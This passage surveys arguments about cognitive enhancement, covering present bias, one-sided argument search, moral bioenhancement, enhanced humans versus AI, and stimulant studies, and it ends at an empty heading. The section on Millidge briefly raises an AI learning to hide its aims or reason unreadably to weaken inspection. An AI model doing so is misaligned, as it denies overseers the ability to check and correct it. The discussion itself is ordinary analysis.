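Learning about a bias without curing it can also change behaviour. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares people who have the same present bias but differ in whether they know it will last. In its main example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. A patient person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses only the film worth 3.

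Someone who gives everything later than today half its proper weight is naive if they expect to be patient from next week onwards. In the first week, a naive person compares a loss of 3 today with half of next week's 5, which is 2.5, and puts the report off. They put it off again in the second week, when they compare 5 with 4, and in the third, when they compare 8 with 6.5. They write it in the last week and miss the best film, a loss of 13.

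A person with foresight works backwards. They know they would put the report off in the third week, so waiting in the second week means losing 13. Half of that is 6.5, which is worse than 5, so they would write the report in the second week. This makes it safe to wait in the first week, and they lose 5 in all.

Foresight has the opposite effect if the person has a free ticket to just one of the films. A patient person waits for the best. The naive person skips the first two films because the best one is worth 6.5 to them, even at half weight. They see the third, because 8 today is more than 6.5. The person with foresight knows that they would see the third film if they waited until then, so waiting in the second week is worth only 4 to them, and they would see the second film for 5. Because they know this too, waiting in the first week is worth only 2.5, so they go immediately and see the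 worst film.

| | Patient | Naive | With foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from writing the report | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Value of the film seen | 13 | 8 | 3 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin explain the difference by how foresight changes the harm that giving in today seems to do. Someone who knows they will keep putting off a chore sees that delay is harmful, while someone who knows they will give in to a treat anyway sees little point in holding out. The same reasoning might help a smoker quit but lead someone who feels sure of becoming addicted to start now.

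Even a slight bias can do serious harm. Suppose someone gives later events 95 per cent of their proper weight, and a chore gets 5 per cent more unpleasant each week until a deadline 52 weeks away. A naive person always prefers to wait one more week, so the chore ends up 12.6 times as bad. A person with foresight puts it off for a week at most. If a reward grows by 5 per cent a week instead, the naive person waits until the week before the deadline and gets 12 times the original amount, while the person with foresight takes it in the first week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, however small the bias, naivety can be disastrous when the unpleasantness is immediate, and foresight can be disastrous when the reward is immediate.

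The standard for comparing outcomes in these results is what the person would want if they gave all future weeks equal weight. This fits the definition of self-control as acting on one's considered aims. By this standard, foresight makes self-control worse in the film example, even though the person's beliefs are more accurate.

Small changes to the model can remove or reverse the harm, though. In another example, the films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and the bias is again one half. Foresight lowers the value from 11 to 6 when the person has one ticket, but raises the total from 17 to 32 when they have two and can see at most one film a week, because skipping the first film prevents them from using up both tickets too early. Uncertainty about one's future behaviour might also stop the chain of reasoning that leads to giving in at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin think foresight usually helps.

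The problem disappears if people can commit themselves in advance. In the first week of the original example, the person with foresight values the best film at 6.5 and the worst at 3, so they would gladly exchange their ticket for one valid only in the fourth week. The naive person would see no need to, so foresight becomes an advantage, but only if such an exchange is possible.

### Searching one side of a question

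Reasoning also goes wrong when people collect evidence selectively. Imagine a question with five good arguments on each side, each strong enough to double the odds in its favour. Someone who found and weighed all ten would end up at 50 per cent. But someone who looks only for support reaches odds of 4 to 1 after two arguments, or 80 per cent confidence, and 32 to 1 after five, or 97 per cent. After *k* arguments, their confidence is

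*2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 1)*.

In a simple model of myside bias, a person looks mainly for arguments that support their own view. Every argument they find is sound, but they wrongly treat the arguments as a fair sample. If they get better at finding arguments but no more even-handed, they become more confident without becoming more accurate. We can only find out by experiment whether able people search this way.

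With a milder bias, by contrast, greater ability first makes a person's calibration worse and then repairs it. Suppose there are twelve arguments on each side, and three-fifths of those the person finds support their view until the supporting ones run out. After five arguments the count is three to two, and they are 67 per cent confident. After twenty it is twelve to eight, and they are 94 per cent confident. They have now found every supporting argument, so the last four all count against their view and bring their confidence back to 50 per cent. Someone who never looked at the other side would find twelve supporting arguments and remain almost certain.

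A reasoner who knew that the search was one-sided could correct for it by asking how likely the search was to find this much support if the claim were false. If the search would have found five supporting arguments either way, finding them is no evidence for the claim, and confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) explains the principle with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If they chose those three tosses in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 89 per cent. If they reported every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is only 6 per cent.

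For arguments, the size of the correction depends on the searcher's skill. Say that a search finds six supporting arguments on average if a claim is true and three if it is false, and that the number varies randomly around these averages according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Finding *k* arguments should then multiply the odds by

*2ᵏ × e⁻³*, or about *2ᵏ / 20*.

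Each argument still doubles the odds, but dividing by 20 accounts for the support that a true claim should have produced. Five arguments now justify 61 per cent confidence and two justify only 17 per cent, so a thorough search that finds little support is evidence against the claim.

If the person becomes twice as good at finding arguments, the averages rise to twelve and six, so they will typically find six arguments for a false claim. They should then be 14 per cent confident in the claim, but if they still judge six arguments by their old standard, they will be 76 per cent confident. Even someone who had corrected perfectly for the bias could therefore become overconfident after a sudden gain in ability, and would have to learn how much less support a given number of arguments now provides.

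People can suspect evidence of being selective only when they dislike its conclusion, and Yudkowsky warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments this way. Someone who already knows the best case for their own side has no reason to assume that an opponent is hiding further evidence for that side, so the opponent's evidence still counts.

### Claims from writing on rationality

In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky applies this worry to teaching people about biases. He once told his mother that experts who say they are 99 per cent confident are right only about 70 per cent of the time. He added that she should be equally sceptical of herself, but she was delighted with the statistic and said she would use it all the time. An acquaintance dismissed experts as overconfident and then made an elaborate and doubtful forecast of his own.

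The search model supports the warning with one change. Suppose a person knows all five arguments on each side, then learns about a bias that lets them dismiss three of the five on the side they dislike. Their confidence rises from 50 to 89 per cent. If they applied the same standard to both sides, two arguments would remain on each, and their confidence would stay at 50 per cent. Knowing about the bias does harm only because they apply it unevenly. Yudkowsky responded by changing the order of his teaching so that he always explains how people protect their own views before he mentions overconfidence.

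He also writes that information would never have negative expected utility for "a true Bayesian", meaning someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses accordingly. Such a person could always act as they would have without the information, so they never expect to lose by having it. The film example shows that this also requires aims that stay consistent over time. The person with foresight has perfectly accurate beliefs and still does worse, because what they want in the first week differs from what they will want in the third.

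In *Incremental Progress and the Valley*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues more broadly that the theorems about ideal reasoning apply only to perfect reasoners, and that no theorem guarantees an improvement from each step towards the ideal. He is right, since curing overconfidence in the effort model lowers the value from 49.98 to 45.5. LessWrong's *Valley of Bad Rationality* uses that name for the period when someone learning to reason better does worse than before, until further learning leaves them better off.

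Crossing the valley may not be worthwhile. In the effort model, the person who corrects both errors ends up at 50, a gain of only 0.02 after a temporary loss of 4.5. Someone who stops halfway has only the loss. Yudkowsky replies that refusing one step means giving up all the later ones, which is persuasive if the later steps are large and the person is likely to take them. He admits that nobody can promise this. His evidence is mostly his own experience with confusing questions, and he says that his knowledge of motivation and happiness is still crude. People can also use the idea of a valley to excuse any failure, by telling anyone who gets worse that they have not gone far enough.

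A better reason to cross the valley is that errors which cancel in one kind of task may not cancel in another. When the benefit of effort is immediate, present bias does not reduce effort, so the overconfident person works too hard and gets 42 instead of 50. If half of their tasks bring immediate benefits and half bring delayed ones, they average about 46 with both errors and 47.75 with only the overconfidence corrected. Correcting it helps unless more than about 64 per cent of their tasks have delayed benefits. People in a stable job might therefore do better to keep a useful illusion, but people whose circumstances keep changing have more to gain from losing it.

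In *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), Phil Goetz describes a different pair of errors. People often hold a dangerous belief but never act on it, because they have a blind spot about what it implies. Those raised in a religion learn which of its commands everyone ignores, while new converts may try to obey them all. Goetz fears that a little reason can remove the blind spot but leave the belief. The second-best argument applies here too, because the false belief and the failure to draw conclusions from it cancel each other out.

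Goetz's evidence is weak. One reader pointed out that people who convert as adults have chosen a radical change, so they may have been more zealous to begin with. Goetz also notes that over half of 75 Muslim terrorists in one study had attended a Western college, but without a comparison group of similar people who did not become terrorists, we can learn little from this about how education affected them.

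The logic is incomplete too. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) restates the danger as learning that P implies Q while holding a bad belief P. But a person who finds Q absurd can give up P instead. Someone might be 90 per cent sure of P and 1 per cent sure of Q, and treat them as unrelated. If they then learn that P implies Q, they should rule out the case where P is true and Q is false. By the rules of probability, their confidence in P should fall to 8 per cent, and their confidence in Q should rise only to 9 per cent. The danger Goetz describes comes from accepting Q because of P without treating doubt about Q as a reason to doubt P. His advice to take notice when a conclusion seems repulsive is a rough reminder to consider that doubt.

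Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends people who refuse to be argued into things. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in that field and should trust the professors. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the belief he started with.

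A numerical example supports Alexander's argument. Suppose 10 of 1,000 strange claims are true. A person who can follow only a tenth of the arguments for them, and believes whatever they can follow, will accept 1 true claim and 99 false ones. If they learn to follow nine-tenths of the arguments but get no better at spotting flaws, they will accept 9 true claims and 891 false ones. To avoid holding more false beliefs than before, they must also learn to reject about eight in nine of the arguments for false claims that now seem convincing. Alexander therefore suggests that taking ideas seriously should be the last skill a person learns.

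But the person in this example believes every argument they find convincing. If they remembered that only 1 per cent of such claims are true, they could follow every argument and still keep their confidence low. Refusing to listen also has a drawback, because somebody has to notice when the accepted view is wrong. Alexander accepts this and is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments. His case is strongest for someone outside their own field, where they cannot tell good arguments from bad but can find out what the experts think.

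### Abilities that multiply, and weakest links

In many tasks, raising one ability alone cannot do harm. Suppose a doctor must ask the right questions, read the tests correctly and choose the right drug to help a patient. If the chances of success at these steps are 90, 90 and 50 per cent, and the steps are independent, the doctor succeeds about 41 per cent of the time. Perfect questioning would raise this to 45 per cent, while raising the chance of choosing the right drug to 90 per cent would raise it to 73 per cent. Improving the weakest step can help the most, but improving any step helps.

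Sometimes the weakest part of a system alone limits its output. A kitchen that can chop vegetables for 60 meals an hour but cook only 20 will serve 20. Doubling the chopping speed would waste money, but it would not reduce the number of meals. If memory and judgement combined in this way, and judgement were the weaker of the two, improving memory alone would make decisions neither better nor worse.

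The models differ in how their parts interact. In the kitchen, more chopping capacity is never worse, whatever the cooks can do. In the effort model, the best amount of confidence depends on the strength of present bias, so a person can have too little or too much. But multiplication is safe only while every factor is positive. A factor that measures how well a person's aims serve what they care about could be negative, and greater ability would then increase the damage.

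An experiment could tell these cases apart by raising the two capacities one after the other and measuring performance after each change. If two errors had been cancelling, performance should fall after the first change and recover after the second. If the second capacity had been limiting performance, raising the first should make no difference until the second was raised too. Researchers who tested people only before and after both changes would see an improvement in either case and miss the temporary harm in the first.

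## Arguments about greater ability without greater wisdom

Some arguments against cognitive enhancement do not assume that it harms the mind. A person could become more dangerous without getting worse at anything, like a three-year-old who gains an adult's strength. The danger can also come from people who were never enhanced. If enhanced scientists make a terrible weapon cheap enough for anyone to build, other people could use it, however kind the scientists are.

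### Harm is easier than benefit

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu applied this worry to human survival. They argued that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Science keeps giving small groups more destructive power, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up. Among billions of people, a few will be wicked enough to use that power. Persson and Savulescu concluded that cognitive enhancement would have to go together with moral enhancement, meaning a biological increase in altruism and the sense of justice. They thought everyone should have to use moral enhancement if safe and effective methods ever existed. In later work, quoted in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, they wrote that people's growing powers "must be balanced by moral enhancement on our part". Balance here means that power should grow no faster than restraint.

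An example with invented numbers shows why they wanted moral enhancement to reach everybody. Suppose each person with the means to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a thousand people have the means, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent. If a million people do, it is 63 per cent. Making all million of them ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe would cut the yearly risk to about 10 per cent, but a catastrophe would still be more likely than not within a decade.

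Persson and Savulescu illustrated their first claim with the 2007 Virginia Tech shootings, where one man killed 32 people in minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time. John Harris called this "manifestly absurd" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). For example, in 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century.

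Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody else had put them in danger. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to save one. They also compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. If a person's survival this year depends on 20 conditions, each 99 per cent likely to hold, the chance of surviving is 82 per cent. Guaranteeing one of the conditions raises it to 83 per cent, while destroying one lowers it to zero.

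This seems right about what one person can do alone, but it does not show that the world becomes more dangerous as people become cleverer, because far more people try to prevent disasters than to cause them. Benson-Tilsen uses the same premise to argue for enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he points out that anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but only someone who knows where to cut, and what to do afterwards, can heal one. If doing good takes more ideas than doing harm, extra brainpower should mainly help those who want to do good.

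The effect of greater ability depends on how able people already are. Suppose a harmful project requires solving 3 problems, the defence against it requires solving 10, and people have the same chance of solving each problem.

| Chance of solving each problem | Chance that the harmful project works | Chance that the defence works |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
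| 95% | 86% | 60% |

An increase from 30 to 60 per cent helps the attackers and does almost nothing for the defenders, but an increase from 90 to 95 per cent helps the defenders more. Persson and Savulescu's fear applies to weapons that people cannot quite make yet, while Benson-Tilsen's hope applies to dangers that people can already create but do not know how to control.

### Whether better reasoning improves morals

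Harris thinks that cognitive enhancement is a large part of moral enhancement. Prejudice usually rests on beliefs, such as the belief that a certain group is dangerous, and education can show that they are false. He credits education, law and public disapproval with greatly reducing racism over a century. He also doubts that wickedness is the main threat. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. Someone who causes a disaster through incompetence needs better understanding more than better motives.

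Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge can weaken racism, but deny that knowledge is enough. People may know that a prejudice is false and still feel it. In Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, old hostilities resurfaced and led to mass killing. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. If the problem is weak motivation, it is unclear how a better understanding of what is right would solve it.

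The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of disaster. Better reasoning should prevent some accidents, because people would foresee more of the consequences of their actions, but it would do little to stop someone from causing a disaster deliberately.

Ronald Bailey, in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, supports Harris with historical evidence. Murders in England fell from 24 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to 0.6, while Western incomes, his stand-in for scientific progress, rose nearly sixtyfold. Greater knowledge therefore need not bring more violence. But policing and government changed over the same centuries, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from better reasoning. Persson and Savulescu also agree that violence has become rarer. They fear a single outbreak with modern weapons, and seven centuries of murder statistics are little evidence about that risk.

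Harris's other objection is about freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that nobody deserves credit for being good if they could not have been otherwise. Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the best people do now. We do not think a kind woman is unfree just because she could never bring herself to torture anyone. This answer is persuasive about the enhanced person's choices, but less so about the decision to enhance them. A government that gave everyone the drug would have to decide what counts as good, and could get it wrong.

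Moral enhancement could also be unbalanced. Harris worries that a drug might not target aversions precisely enough. Strong aversions are part of a sound moral response to cruelty, so a drug that weakened aversion to other races might also weaken aversion to torturers. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to him, maintains that drugs could alter such emotions even if beliefs cause them, but concedes that reckless use could make people morally worse.

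Another possibility is that cognitive ability cannot be raised on its own. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of this debate, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon hold that cognitive and moral enhancement are connected in principle. This view has some merit if the aim is to make someone a good thinker in the full sense, since good thinking requires honesty about one's own mistakes. But improving memory with a drug, or choosing an embryo for a high predicted IQ, would not necessarily produce that honesty.

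### The cost of waiting

If moral enhancement should come first, and nobody knows how to do it, cognitive enhancement might have to wait a very long time. Harris says people would meanwhile go on dying of diseases that quicker science could have cured. Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that the delay would be self-defeating, because scientists would need to learn much more before they could make people kinder by biological means. Gordon and Ragonese make the same point in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

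Persson and Savulescu say they never asked anyone to wait. They had called scientific progress worse "in one respect" and left the overall balance open, and they want cognitive enhancement to speed up the search for moral enhancement. But their critics had some excuse for misreading them. Bailey quotes a 2008 passage in which they call the growth of knowledge "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". By 2011 they were suggesting that technology has been a net harm since around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means to destroy all life, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

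They had compared progress to a lottery that offers a 2 per cent chance of a small gain and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, and said that only someone "almost crazy" would enter. Fenton objects that the gain may be "small" for people who are already rich and healthy, but many others live with disease, disability or failing crops. More importantly, she argues that refusing to enhance people could itself put survival at risk, for instance if climate change got out of control before anyone found a remedy.

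Persson and Savulescu later defended giving special weight to even a slight risk of catastrophe. That counts against Fenton's point about poverty and disease, but not against her point about survival. If cognitive enhancement added a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction through new weapons but removed a 2 in 1,000 chance from other causes, going ahead would be safer however much weight extinction deserves. The disagreement therefore depends on the size of the two risks, which neither side has measured. Fenton's climate example may also exaggerate what cleverness can do, since governments have been slow to use even the remedies they have.

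### Very large gains in intelligence

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* applies the same worry to the very large gains in IQ that he hopes for. His main concern is whether such gains would make it more likely that someone builds an AI more capable than people and loses control of it. One objection, under the heading "More capable but not wiser", is that if wisdom is independent of IQ, raising IQ alone would produce people who are better at developing dangerous technology but no better at deciding whether to develop it. He collected the objections to test his own position and warns that he doesn't believe all of them as stated. He also assumes that the enhancement would be open to everyone, so its supporters cannot answer the objection by promising to give it only to good people.

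Several objections in *HIA and X-risk part 2* concern whether other people could correct those who had been enhanced. Ordinary people might be less able to notice when someone much cleverer was mistaken, lying or overconfident, just as parents who can't follow their child's mathematics can't check the homework. They might also be worse at passing on values, offering companionship or enforcing rules. Enhanced people, meanwhile, might see how badly the world is run and decide that it needed a drastic and hasty remedy.

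Greater ability could lead to overconfidence. Someone who is always the cleverest person in the room gets used to being right, and may come to trust their own judgement about when it is acceptable to break a rule. This could happen without any change in the brain that affects calibration, simply because they would hear fewer good objections. The company of equals should help, but Benson-Tilsen fears that the first enhanced people might form a close community and make the same mistakes. Five reviewers who each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw will all miss it about once in 400 cases if their errors are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they think exactly alike.

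He also suspects that the first people to use the technology might be unusually reckless or dismissive of convention. If so, a study that compared them with everyone else could find poor judgement that the enhancement had not caused.

On the other side, Benson-Tilsen relies partly on the reversal test. Few people think that humanity would be safer if everyone were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence is probably safer. His own list includes a good reply, which is that laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change in either direction might do harm. This is a stronger objection to a sudden increase than to a gradual one.

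He also argues that judgement and wisdom involve difficult thinking, such as working out what matters or how to persuade a society to behave better. More capable people might do this more effectively. Yet he concedes that some of the necessary work depends on patience, humility and persistence, which are less closely tied to IQ, so a lack of them could limit what a gain in IQ achieves.

Overall, he thinks amplification would probably be "quite helpful" in reducing the danger from AI, though he says he is not sure (*New cause area*, 2026). In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he chose the limit of seven standard deviations because going further would add needless risk.

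One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues from experience that good strategic judgement has little to do with intelligence. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Other estimates in the discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, but the exact figure makes little difference to the argument.

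The inference is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody, however intelligent, works on any particular problem. Suppose 1,000 people work on this one, and 300 of them belong to the top 11 million. Then about 1 in 37,000 of the very intelligent would work on it, compared with 1 in 11 million of everyone else. A very intelligent person would be about 300 times as likely to help, even though nearly all very intelligent people did something else. The commenter is right that intelligence is not enough, and the number of very intelligent people making the problem worse would also matter. Benson-Tilsen replied that he still expected amplification to be very valuable. He added that the objection also makes it more valuable to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to improve the culture in which enhanced children would grow up.

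### Enhanced people compared with AI

Some people who fear AI see cleverer humans as the safer alternative. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes humans as "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. In this debate, aligning an AI or a person means getting their aims to match what is good for everyone. But Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that this would be harder with genetically enhanced people than with machines.

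Millidge starts from what we already know about people. They want power and status, some of them are skilled deceivers, and power tends to corrupt them. Researchers can inspect an AI's internal workings, choose what it learns from, stop it and return it to an earlier state, but they can do none of this to a person. Experiments on how genes affect character would also be very slow. Researchers can copy an AI that turns out well, whereas every enhanced person would be different. Millidge asks whether we would imprison enhanced people for life if a tenth of them turned out to be brilliant psychopaths.

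*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies directly that values depend fairly smoothly on how a being is built and raised, so slightly altered people raised in slightly altered societies should have values much like ours. The change would also be slow, giving governments time to respond. Enhanced people would grow up in many different families and countries, with no single company in charge of them. They would need the same air and food as everyone else, and most would share the ordinary horror of killing. A commenter adds that the other enhanced people could deal with a few psychopaths among them, who, unlike an AI, could not copy themselves.

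Both sides are partly right, because safety depends on how good the initial values are and how well others can correct them. If 95 per cent of enhanced people turned out well and nobody could correct the rest, they would be as safe as an AI that turned out well only half the time but whose makers caught and repaired nine in ten failures. Millidge is confident that AI can be corrected, but inspection is less useful if an AI learns to hide its aims or to reason in ways that people cannot read. His opponents trust enhanced people to start with good values, on the grounds that small changes to a person produce small changes in values. That claim is weakest for the enormous gains that some of them want.

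Most of Millidge's reasons would hold even if enhancement did not change people's character, because ordinary people are already selfish, hard to inspect and impossible to reset. He gives little reason to think that greater intelligence would make them worse, but some reason to think that nobody would have a good way to correct the problem if it did.

### Power, interests and reflection

People who worry about the values of enhanced humans may be worried about quite different things. The simplest is that a person's values stay the same while their power to act on them grows. A man who wants to ruin a rival, for example, would do it more thoroughly. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence the holy grail of AI safety* gives factory farming as an example of what human intelligence has already done, and wants "two steps in morality for every step in capability". This is not destabilisation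 in the sense used here, though it could do more damage than any other outcome in this debate.

The form of the enhancement might instead change what a person cares about. Benson-Tilsen mentions that a method could favour some kinds of thinking over others, or affect interests directly. Someone who became far better with symbols, but no better at reading faces, might come to care less about friends and more about puzzles without having found any reason to think that friends matter less. Knowing that they are enhanced, or being persecuted for it, could also change a person's interests. If the method causes the change, people enhanced in different ways should change in different directions.

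Values might also change because people understand more. Someone who works out how much good their savings could do abroad may start giving money away. *HIA and X-risk part 1* counts this as a benefit, since values depend on understanding and understanding takes intelligence. People should be able to explain their reasons for such a change to others, and people enhanced by different methods should tend to arrive at the same change.

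One commenter on the reply to Millidge suggested looking for evidence in puberty, when new desires appear. If high intelligence tends to make goals develop in strange ways, clever adolescents should change more strangely than others. The commenter did not know of anyone who had checked.

### Distortion and growth

Suppose a man trains his ear until he can hear every wrong note, and no longer enjoys the songs he used to dance to. He may call this growth even if his old dancing partners consider it a loss. A change in values is even harder to judge, because the person's standard for judging it may have changed too.

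If we judge a person's new values by the ones they held before they changed, nearly every moral improvement counts as damage. A slave owner who came to see slavery as evil would be worse by his earlier standard. Millidge similarly argues that most past societies would have been appalled by today's values. But if we judge by the values the person holds afterwards, successful brainwashing counts as acceptable.

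The reply to Millidge is that it matters how a change in values comes about. If an accident led our descendants to fill the universe with tiny, worthless molecular shapes, that would not show that we should have wanted this all along. It might if they reached the same conclusion by thinking carefully and becoming better versions of themselves. Similarly, we respect a friend who gives up meat after reading about farms more than one who does so after a head injury.

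Enhancement makes the test harder to apply because it alters the mind that does the careful thinking. An enhancement that weakened sympathy might leave a person perfectly able to reflect, but each time they would conclude that sympathy had been a weakness. Their approval would therefore be weak evidence that the change was good.

Some checks do not depend entirely on the enhanced person's own judgement. People could write down beforehand which changes they would welcome and which they would regard as damage. Someone might hope to care about more people than before, and ask their friends to step in if they cared about fewer. Even an incomplete list would help to distinguish changes that were merely unexpected from those that betrayed the person's original values. Researchers could also compare people enhanced by different methods. The commenter who would rely on enhanced psychopaths being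 outnumbered imagines handing the future to ten clones of himself, each with different genetic edits, so that no single error would affect them all. If nine of the ten came to despise their old friends, it would be harder to blame a particular edit, though greater intelligence itself might still have misled them.

Enhanced people could also explain their new values to people who had not changed. An explanation that others can follow is some evidence of growth, but someone very good at arguing can make a bad idea sound convincing. Listeners should give more weight to facts they can check for themselves than to how persuasive they find the case.

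These comparisons with an earlier self are impossible for the genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen favours, because a child who grew from an edited embryo never had any other values to lose. The child might have cared about different things without the edits, but the same could be said of a different school or different parents, and we do not usually call their influence a distortion. The child could later judge whether they were glad of the edits, but other people would still be entitled to ask whether the edits had made the child more likely to hurt them.

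## Experiments with drugs and brain stimulation

Researchers can test the same adult with and without a drug, a comparison they can't make for a child who grew from an edited embryo. They can give the person a stimulant one week and a placebo the next, without saying which is which, and attribute any consistent difference to the drug. In brain stimulation studies, some people receive sham stimulation, a brief current that feels like the real thing but should have no effect. Most of these experiments last between a few hours and a few days and change performance only slightly.

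### Stimulants and a packing problem

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Some students and office workers without a diagnosis take these drugs hoping to work better. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested all three drugs on people solving the knapsack problem, which takes more than concentration to solve.

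The person sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and looks for the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The obvious method, which is to keep adding whichever item has the most value per kilogram, can miss the best set. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth 66, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth 50. The obvious method takes the 6 kg item, which leaves no room for anything else, but the best choice is the two 5 kg items, worth 100 together.

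Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in random order. After 90 minutes they attempted each of eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen displayed the running totals, so the task required little memory or arithmetic. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right.

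People found the best set about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference to this (P = 0.11). On the drugs, they reached a slightly lower total value (P = 0.02), even though they worked harder.

| Drug | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves of items in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil | 9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) |

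According to the University of Cambridge, people spent about 50 per cent longer on problems when taking methylphenidate than when taking a placebo. On the drug, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones without it.

People gained less value per move on all three drugs, partly because they made more moves. Someone who reaches 95 per cent of the best possible value in 20 moves gains 4.75 points per move, while someone who takes 26 moves to reach the same value gains only 3.65. The first full knapsack each person put together is better evidence of worse thinking. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution (P = 0.003), which suggests that people began less systematically. They then kept going for longer, much as the persistence model would predict for someone who already stops at about the right time.

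### Whether the best performers suffered most

Bowman and colleagues also report that people who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and those below average tended to rise above it. The correlation between results on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. This looks like evidence that stimulants harm the most able people most.

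Regression to the mean could explain some of it. Someone who does unusually well one day was probably lucky as well as able, and will tend to do worse on another day whatever they take. Bowman and colleagues reject this explanation because they randomised the order of the drugs. But random order only prevents practice or boredom from favouring one drug, and does not remove luck from the placebo scores.

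Luck alone can bring the best performers' scores closer to the average, but not below it as a group. If the scores were pure luck, the correlation would be zero, and a quarter of the top quarter would land in the bottom quarter by chance. So if the negative correlations compare people's actual results on placebo and on the drug, they need another explanation.

They may not be comparing actual results, though, because the statistical model estimates separate effects for each person's "average productivity and impact of drugs". If the figures for methylphenidate are impacts, meaning differences from placebo, then a lucky day on placebo raises a person's placebo figure and lowers their methylphenidate figure. Suppose a drug does nothing and people's results on different days have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between their placebo result and their change on the drug would then be −0.5,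 close to what the researchers found. A second placebo session would have shown how much the ranking changes without a drug, but each person had only one. The average decline in the quality of people's first attempts is therefore better established than the reversal.

The volunteers also took standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and the ability to stop an action. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect their performance on the knapsack problem. Someone who did better on a memory test after taking a stimulant could therefore infer little about whether it helped them with harder decisions.

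### Confidence without sleep

Bostrom and Sandberg's caution about stimulants raised the worry that a drug might remove the feeling of tiredness but leave judgement impaired. Baranski and Pigeau (1997), in *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, tested part of this worry by keeping volunteers awake for 64 hours. The volunteers judged images, did mental addition and rated their own performance. Those on placebo performed worse as they went without sleep, but remained good at judging their performance. Those who took 20 mg of dextroamphetamine also judged themselves well. Those who took 300 mg of modafinil overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after the dose.

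A drug can improve someone's performance and still make them overconfident. Suppose sleep loss cuts a person's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent, and they know it. If a drug raises their accuracy to 80 per cent and their confidence to 90, they are better at the task but worse calibrated. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), 16 people drove a simulator after a night awake. Modafinil helped them stay in their lane but had less effect on how often they left the road, and it may have made them overconfident on short trips. Whether such a drug makes people safer depends on what they do with the extra confidence. A driver who would otherwise have called a taxi could be in more danger after taking it.

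The effect is much less certain in people who have slept. *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues, 2004) tested a similar dose in 18 rested adults. Modafinil improved their alertness, motivation and reaction time, and their confidence in individual answers stayed well calibrated. They were slightly overconfident when rating their performance on a whole task, but this was not statistically significant. The study was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result for dextroamphetamine shows that a stimulant can sustain performance without causing overconfidence, so the overconfidence may be specific to modafinil, or to a large dose of it in very tired people.

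### Decisions without sleep

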